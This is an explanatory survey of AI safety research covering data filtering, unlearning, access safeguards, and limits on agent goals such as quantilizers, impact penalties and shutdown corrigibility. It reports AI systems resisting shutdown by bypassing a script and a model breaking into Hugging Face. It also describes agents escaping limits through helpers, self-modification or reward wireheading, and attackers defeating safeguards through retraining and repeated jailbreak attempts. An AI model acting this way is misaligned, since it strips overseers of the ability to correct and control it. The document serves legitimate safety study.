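O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train language models that know ordinary biology but lack the parts most relevant to a biological attack. As a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. Their full filter has four steps:

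1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every document in the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contain too few of them to matter and go straight into training.
3. A classifier, which is a small model that has learned from labelled examples, reads the other 8 per cent and estimates how likely each document is to be about the unwanted topics.
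4. The program discards the documents that score above a threshold.

Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training needed, because searching for words takes little computation and the classifier processes only a small share of the data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They preferred to discard too much rather than too little, so in the main stage of training they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, including harmless ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the share of unwanted documents that the filter caught at 98 per cent, but calculate that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

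Checking what the models had learned was hard, because a model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

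They then attacked their own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the unwanted topics. This took about 10,000 steps, or adjustments of the weights. The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the protections added after training, but it did not bring back any of the filtered knowledge.

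O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good text for retraining may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody yet knows how much good text an attacker would need.

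An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy on other subjects did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model already knew little about these weapons, and the researchers didn't try to restore the lost knowledge by retraining. They also found it hard to choose a filter. The classifier that did best on artificial examples slightly raised the score on harmful questions when they added it to the filter for real training data.

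Some companies filter the training data for models they release, but they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

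### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information a user gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking them once without the abstracts and once with them. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

Circuit breaking, one of the later protections in the comparison, did better here. It trains a model so that text on a forbidden topic disrupts the model's internal processing, and these models did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore work against different attacks, and a developer can use both.

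| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the unwanted subject | Resists for a long time | Fails quickly | Resists for a long time |
| Putting the facts in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retraining and then putting the facts in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model's ability to use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt is a more serious weakness for agents, which can search the web for information they lack. O'Brien and colleagues answer that the model adds little if the information is easy to find, because a person could find it without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a strong model that can read forty papers, work out which ones conflict, and explain the result to a beginner.

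The same weakness can be useful if a model runs only on its developer's own servers. The developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for vetted users, and give everyone else the model without the database.

### Filtering single words

A document can be harmless as a whole and still contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology. Such a filter can remove a phrase about salmonella from an article about growing vegetables and keep the rest.

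After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with results matching those of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria in one answer, and it scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology because of the filtering, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

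Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They suggest that the filtered model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising harm. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to make such a model treat two filtered subjects differently.

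### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text, and it produces a model that can't help even trusted experts. Gradient routing addresses both problems. A gradient is the set of adjustments to a model's weights that would reduce its error on a training example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to block some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training should remove what the model learned from those examples.

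Shilov and colleagues developed a variant and tried it on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from Wikipedia. They wanted to remove biology, so they reserved a small part of each layer for it, including 64 of the 4,096 neurons. Training then depended on the text:

- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved part.
- For a tenth of the other text, the program switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
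- The remaining text trained the whole network in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. For any given level of general knowledge, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, even when the filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

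The method also copes well with missing labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to delete its Spanish afterwards. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The method probably does better because the reserved part of the model starts to specialise in Spanish early on, and unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes that part too.

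Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules. One of their models had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need 16 runs. In the five versions they compared, deleting modules worked nearly as well as never training on the relevant data, and the removal also withstood retraining. When half of the training data had no labels, deleting modules removed abilities better than filtering did.

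Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the method continued to work as the models got larger. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its products. Researchers do not yet know how to train such a model to follow instructions, as any chatbot must.

### Erasing an ability after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to train one from the beginning. It needs some examples of what the model should forget and some of what it should keep. In one simple method, further training reduces the following total:

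Total = error on text to keep − error on text to forget

One method trains the model to minimize a loss that falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted subject. A second method, MaxEnt, trains the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely when that subject comes up. A third, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern.

These methods can make a model do poorly on ordinary tests of dangerous knowledge, but the effect is easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this kind with at most several hundred steps of retraining. Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with the alternatives by measuring how much retraining it took to restore a model's biology knowledge to the level of an unprotected model.

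| Method | Retraining steps | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the part reserved for biology | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Step counts from different experiments are not directly comparable. A step here used about eight times as much biology text as a step in *Deep Ignorance*.

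The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies between experiments. It was more than tenfold for O'Brien and colleagues and about sevenfold here. When Rathi and Radford removed single tokens, restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much when they filtered whole documents. Many documents about other subjects probably mention medicine in passing, so a document filter leaves much of it behind.

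In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues investigated why unlearned abilities return so fast. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by behavior alone, this is as good as unlearning can get. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights must still have contained something useful for Korean. A third model, which started with random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

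Developers can make unlearning harder to reverse by distilling the model into an untrained network afterwards. The new network learns from the old one's outputs, so it picks up little of the ability that remains hidden in the old one's weights. Michaud and colleagues found distillation less efficient than pruning for making a specialised model, but here starting from an untrained network is an advantage. In tests on Korean and arithmetic, distilled models were much harder to retrain in the unlearned ability than models that had only been through unlearning. A few were nearly as hard to retrain as models that had never seen the unwanted data.

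Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

New weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

The number α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes. When α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. Values in between disrupt the hidden ability but leave enough of the network intact that the repair takes less computing power. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power and needing labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

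That is still most of the cost of training a model, and frontier systems are expensive to train. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs, though they would still have to guard the original model.

Unlearning can also harm abilities that the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports more of this damage in models where the unwanted subject overlaps with others inside the network. It compares six models trained with the gradient method of Shilov and colleagues for between 0 and 100 per cent of their training steps, which separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. Since an ordinary language model's skills seem to be spread across the network, a developer who may later want to remove a subject would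 do better to separate it during training.

### Missing knowledge and missing skill

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the information in an abstract when given one, so they lacked facts but still had the skill to apply them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic material and found that some tricks worked better on those models than on unfiltered ones.

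Rare facts are easier to remove from training data because every filter misses some documents. Suppose a filter catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents and its misses are independent. A fact that appears in 5 documents has about a 90 per cent chance of being removed entirely (0.98^5). For a fact that appears in 100 documents, the chance is about 13 per cent. One or two surviving mentions may be too few for a model to learn the fact, but larger models generally need fewer mentions.

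General skills such as programming and reasoning are much harder to remove, because nearly all the documents that teach them are harmless and no small set of documents contains them. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that hacking depends heavily on both skills. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, and deleting it made their model worse at predicting text about cybersecurity. They did not report whether the model could still break into a computer without the module, and models of that size would be poor at hacking anyway. Shilov and colleagues likewise warn that their measure, how badly a model predicts biology text, may not reflect what the model can do in practice. There is therefore much better evidence that knowledge can be removed than that a skill like hacking can.

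A sufficiently capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed, but the models in these experiments were far too weak to show how much a model could recover by reasoning. It would be even harder to keep this knowledge out of a model that continued to learn as it worked, since it could retain what was in the papers users showed it.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering sets large models back more than small ones, compared with unfiltered models of the same size, and Roland and colleagues found the same. But Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. A future filtered model could therefore know more about a dangerous subject than an unfiltered model that worried people a few years earlier.

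### One model under different safeguards

When an ability is too useful to remove, a developer can limit access to it. Removing a model's hacking skill, for example, would take it away from defenders too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model under different safeguards, and the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking. A developer can set different limits for different users, and can tighten or relax them without training a new model.

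According to Roland and colleagues, companies train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that detect and block dangerous ones, and vet the people who get fewer restrictions. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, so a prompt written to get around the safeguards (a jailbreak) can still bring it out. Vetting usually applies to a whole model, so a virologist who needs one sensitive ability may have to be trusted with all of them.

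A classifier with a low error rate gives little protection if an attacker can make unlimited attempts. Suppose it blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and an attacker keeps rewording the same one. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the company closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, though the attacker may open more accounts. Much of the protection therefore comes from noticing and stopping suspicious users.

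Anyone who stole the weights would get the dangerous ability without the company's classifiers, and could retrain the model to stop refusing. For the same reason, a company can't rely on these limits when it publishes a model's weights.

Limits on users also do little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, as the unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards for a model's public version may not apply to the copies its developer tests and uses internally, which may have the fewest restrictions.

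Removable modules could make some limits on access more secure. A company could give most users a model with the virology module deleted and give the complete model only to vetted laboratories. Jailbreaking the public version would then reveal much less about virology, though the company would still have to guard the complete model. The method would probably help least with hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skill that would remain in the general part of the network.

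## Whether an agent can be given a limited goal

Restrictions on users don't restrain the model itself, so a developer might also try to limit the system's goals. An agent with dangerous abilities would be much less of a threat if it pursued a modest goal, achieved it and stopped. Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI, which would paint the cars pink and then stop, depends on this being possible.

A limited goal can have three kinds of problem. It may be incoherent, meaning that its requirements contradict each other and no agent could meet them all. It may be coherent but unstable, because the agent has an easy way around the requirements. Or it may work in theory and in small experiments but be untested in a powerful system. Further testing can settle doubts of the third kind, but it can't make contradictory requirements consistent.

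### Why a modest goal can reward extreme means

The main reason for doubt is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. The goal is harmless, but the agent could calculate more digits with more computers, and anyone who might switch it off is an obstacle.

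That goal has no end, but even an agent with a fixed target can keep making sure it has met the target, like the car painter that always has another coat to add. Suppose an agent cares only about making ten paperclips and is 99 per cent sure that it has. Counting again would make it 99.9 per cent sure.

Penalizing the agent for effort changes this. Suppose success adds 1 to the agent's score, and each recount subtracts 0.001 and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the chance of success by 0.009, which outweighs the penalty. The second would raise it by only 0.0009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops. Aiming for "enough" is therefore coherent, but it is much harder to make sure that the penalty covers everything the agent could do, including getting another machine to do the counting.

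Critics also think instrumental convergence proves less than people suppose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and both from the much stronger claim that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to the general argument, but it offers little reassurance about agents with one small goal, because an agent that cares only about ten paperclips has no other values to restrain it.

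Thorstad adds that language models understand such values. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task, but it counts against the idea of a machine that takes every instruction literally.

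In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that the idea leaves many of an agent's options unranked, so it often can't predict what the agent will do. He expects it to predict better where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is mostly about why agents might treat human override as a cost, accepts that an agent may never do so if its optimisation stops at a threshold. A limited goal could therefore help a great deal if the limit holds.

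### Satisficers and maximisers

"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough, as people usually do when looking for a flat. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a maximiser aims at the single best option, while a satisficer aims at a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it reaches that range. The target has to be realistic, since in the paper's model an agent with too high a target never settles down.

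Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent might not stay limited. His satisficer is content when its expected utility, the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities, reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. But a maximiser would do at least as well by the same measure:

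E[U, if an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisfices U]

If an agent only needs to reach a target level of expected utility, but doing so takes a complicated plan, and the agent can easily rewrite its own code, then the simplest way to satisfice is to turn itself into a maximiser, which will then work out the plan. Armstrong allows for an exception where other agents punish maximisers.

Several readers replied that a satisficer already on course for its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target, while staying the same might not. A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which staying the same fails. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten.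 Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected score is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she has to stop being a satisficer to meet her target.

The example depends on how the target works. Another reader pointed out that there are two ways to cap a score at nine:

| Where the cap applies | Formula | Value of a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips |
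|---|---|---|
| To the average | min(E[paperclips], 9) | 9, because the average is 10 |
| To each outcome | E[min(paperclips, 9)] | Almost nothing |

An agent with the cap on its average would accept this absurd gamble, but one with the cap on each outcome would much prefer nine actual paperclips and would gain nothing by handing control to a maximiser that took such gambles. However, it is still a maximiser with a bounded utility, so unless effort lowers its utility, it has a reason to keep counting. Giving it a score of 1 for eight to eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise would stop it from making too many, but it would still try to be as certain as possible of staying in that range.

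Armstrong's title is a little stronger than his argument. In most cases his satisficer is indifferent to becoming a maximiser, and it has a reason to become one only in cases like Sally's. This indifference is still a problem because his definition includes no rule for choosing between acceptable plans. The agent could meet its target by making ten paperclips at a workbench or by seizing a steelworks. Requiring that the expected score never again fall below the target would not be enough, because, as Armstrong noted, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving bad news.

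### Tools that recommend agents

Armstrong made a similar argument about systems that only give advice. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) considers a tool that is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and might be able to improve itself. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan would be. The plan might not do this openly. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often that it made all the decisions in practice.

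One reader replied that Google Maps doesn't send anyone to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another suggested telling the tool to do a finite job and stop, which would rule out creating an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the tool's own work but doesn't restrict what the plan contains.

He is right about the instruction, but his argument applies only to a tool whose search includes plans that involve itself. It doesn't apply to map software, which searches roads, but a language model asked for a business plan could easily suggest having an AI agent run the business. Even then, a person has to accept the suggestion, so "tools only" is a coherent limit. It lasts only as long as people reject such plans, and they may have good commercial reasons to accept them.

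### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has the rule that Armstrong's satisficer lacked. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a way to get some of the benefit of optimisation without the most extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to their base probabilities.

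If a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and one of them would cause a disaster, the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that plan. Suppose an agent's utility function leaves out the disaster and ranks the same plan first. A maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 chooses at random among the 500 plans the function ranks highest, so its chance is 1 in 500.

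This example is the worst case. A quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. If every action has a cost of zero or more, multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up the results gives

Expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

With q = 0.05, the multiplier is 20. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

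The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many choices. The next table assumes a base risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice, independent choices, and a quantilizer whose risk is always the maximum the bound allows.

| q | Highest risk per choice | Chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simply imitating the base distribution) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
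| 0.05 | 1 in 500 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | More than 99.99% |

Choosing one long plan instead of 1,000 separate actions doesn't help. The base distribution has a risk of about 10 per cent over the whole plan, and 20 times that is more than 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long tasks need an extremely safe base distribution. If its risk were 1 in 10 million per choice, the risk over 1,000 choices at q = 0.05 would be at most 0.2 per cent.

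Getting exceptional plans from a quantilizer also weakens its safety guarantee. If a person would think of a sufficiently good plan only once in a million attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose such plans reliably, and the bound then allows up to a million times the base risk. A quantilizer is therefore a reasonable choice for slightly better office work, but a poor one for finding a cure that no scientist has come close to.

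According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid Armstrong's problem, because handing over to a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution makes such a step very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely take it. It seemed safer in 2015 than it does now to assume that the step would be unlikely. Machine-learning engineers routinely train systems to get the highest possible score, so a distribution based on what engineers do would include it.

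### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model, such as a language model, under suitable conditions. Developers already do something related when they use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. They often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers become too unlike those of an earlier model:

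Score = reward − β × log₂(agent's probability of the answer ÷ trusted model's probability of the answer)

The number β sets how strict the limit is. The logarithm's average over the agent's answers is called the KL divergence, measured here in bits. If the agent is 1,000 times more likely than the trusted model to give an answer, the logarithm for that answer is about 10 bits.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that this limit can fail when the trusted model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. The prediction may be very good in familiar situations, but in an unprecedented one the person might do almost anything, so a careful predictor gives some probability to a great many simple patterns of behaviour. An agent can exploit this by first making something unprecedented happen.

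Suppose that after some bizarre event, the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person would do X from then on, and X earns a high reward. The agent does X. At first X has a low predicted probability, but each repetition raises it, so further repetitions add almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty never exceeds about 10 bits, even if the agent does X for years, and even though X might have horrified the person at the first step.

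Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised predictors. They say present systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but they trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. The problem would also affect a quantilizer whose base distribution came from a learned model of people. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent could then take an action only if every plausible model of the person allowed it, and would have to ask for help when the models disagreed. This repairs the argument, but only in theory so far, and an agent in unfamiliar situations might ask for help constantly.

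### Penalties for side effects

Instead of comparing an agent with a person, a developer can penalise it for changing the world too much. The difficulty lies in measuring change, since every action alters something and most alterations don't matter. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring the change in what the agent would be able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, scores an action a in situation s as

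R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R is the reward for the task.
- Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then pursue some other goal i. These extra goals can be arbitrary.
- ∅ means doing nothing.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula takes the absolute difference, so the agent loses points for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. For example, a robot would lose points for picking up a master key. This penalty is meant to discourage the agent from seeking power.

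In an invented example, a robot has to fetch a cup from behind a glass door. Breaking the door earns a reward of 1 and walking round it earns 0.9. There are two extra goals, keeping the cold out and reaching the far wall, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the door lowers the score it could get for keeping the cold out to 4, while walking round lowers the score it could get for reaching the far wall to 9.8.

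| λ | Break the door | Walk round | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.898 | 0 | Break the door |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0 | Walk round |
| 100 | −29 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

If λ is about right, the method works here without anyone having to tell the robot that doors are valuable. Turner and other colleagues later found that the method reduced side effects in SafeLife, a more complex computer game, even with only one randomly generated extra goal.

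Armstrong has pointed out that the penalty handles helpers badly. Suppose the robot builds a second robot that does whatever the task requires and ignores any other orders from the first. The first robot's ability to keep the cold out or reach the far wall hardly changes, so it incurs almost no penalty. If its abilities did start to rise, the second robot could limit them. The penalty applies only to the first robot, so nothing restrains the second as it carries out the task.

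### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

If developers can't be sure they have chosen a safe goal, it is more important that they can correct the agent later. An agent that permits this is called corrigible. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the conditions in 2015: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves their control as it develops.

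Even the first condition is hard to combine with ordinary goal-seeking. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 2.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
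|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.2 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 6.0 |
| Press | 90% | 2.8 |

An agent that prefers to keep running will prevent its own shutdown. If its developer made shutdown more attractive than continuing, the agent would press the button itself. Thornley proves that any agent satisfying six assumptions will behave this way. Most of these assumptions are standard conditions of rational choice, such as preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

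A developer can therefore look for an assumption to give up. Thorstad describes his dog picking something up on a walk and dropping it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing unless its owner has asked it to stop. An agent could have conditional preferences like this, or could object to tampering with the button as such.

Thornley's own proposal is that the agent should have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. This differs from valuing the two equally. Someone who values two jobs equally will take whichever pays a pound more, but someone who can't rank a career in surgery against one in music won't decide because of a pound. Similarly, slightly better results shouldn't make the agent prefer a longer or shorter run, though it should still prefer better results when two runs are the same length.

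Suppose the agent will make 10 parts if it runs for one hour and 50 if it runs for five. Blocking the shutdown button would take effort and reduce its output by one part, to 9 or 49. Blocking would also make the five-hour run more likely, but the agent doesn't prefer the longer run. Since it would make fewer parts in either case, it has a reason not to block the button. It still works hard, because it prefers making 50 parts in five hours to making 49.

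Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents this way in simple grid worlds. The agents got less reward for run lengths they had recently chosen often. They learned to collect coins effectively while choosing more or less at random between short and long runs. The design is coherent and works at this small scale, but a frontier agent would have many more opportunities to create successors or helpers than a grid world offers. An agent with no preference about how long it runs could also fail to guard against accidents, such as its battery going flat in the middle of a job. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally reduce performance a great deal.

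He also doubts that current models resist shutdown as much as some experiments suggest. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explicitly told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next task, the resistance disappeared. Much of it was probably confusion about which instruction had priority. That is less worrying than a desire to survive, but a model that needs such careful instructions is not yet reliably corrigible.

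### Limits that don't cover what the agent builds

The coherent but unstable proposals share a weakness. Armstrong's satisficer can rewrite itself, his tool can recommend an agent, and the robot with the impact penalty can build a helper. In each case the limit applies to one system, and another system does the dangerous work. A stable limit would have to cover whatever the agent creates or sets in motion, but the agent also needs to write and run programs, since that is much of what people want it for.

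| Proposal | Standing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's six assumptions, a preference for running, and a button left alone | Incoherent | The theorem rules out the combination |
| Satisficing on expected utility | Incomplete as it stands, and unstable | No rule for choosing among acceptable plans |
| A bounded score | Coherent, unstable unless effort is costly | More certainty is always worth having |
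| Advice only | Coherent, unstable | The advice can be to build an agent |
| Staying close to a learned imitator | Coherent, unstable | The imitator is unreliable in new situations |
| Attainable-utility penalty | Coherent, unstable | Helpers escape the penalty |
| Quantilizer | Coherent, unproven at scale | Long tasks need an extremely safe base distribution |
| No preference about running time | Coherent, unproven at scale | Tests on small agents only |

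### Bounded targets in language models

Most of these proposals assume an agent with an explicit score. Language-model agents get their targets in words, and whether they respect a bounded target has to be tested. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks based on biology and economics. One kind of task required the model to keep a quantity near a target while random changes raised and lowered it, much as a body regulates its temperature. Too much was as bad as too little, and the model got feedback after every step. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

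Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then let one of them grow without limit. These are some of the steps from one trial of GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Amount added to A | Amount added to B | A compared with target | B compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | +7 | +354 |
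| 98 | 0 | 320 | 0 | +10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two goals with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep the two goals balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to giving everything to the first goal, and was still doing so when the trial ended. A hint about balance helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

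Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models seem to have an underlying bias towards maximising one thing without limit. They also list another explanation that fits the numbers, which is that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own recent answers. GPT-4o mini was adding 5 to its previous amount at nearly every step, and Haiku had been shifting its split by one unit at a time. Continuing these patterns would produce both results without any drive to maximise. An operator would have too much of B either way, but the remedies differ. Clearing the model's history might stop it from copying a pattern but wouldn't change what it was trying to achieve. The study doesn't show how common the failures are in larger models. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, leaves open whether the cause is limited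 ability, training or something deeper.

A bounded reward in training may not solve the problem either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines how reinforcement-learning agents with such rewards can wirehead, or obtain the reward signal without doing the task.

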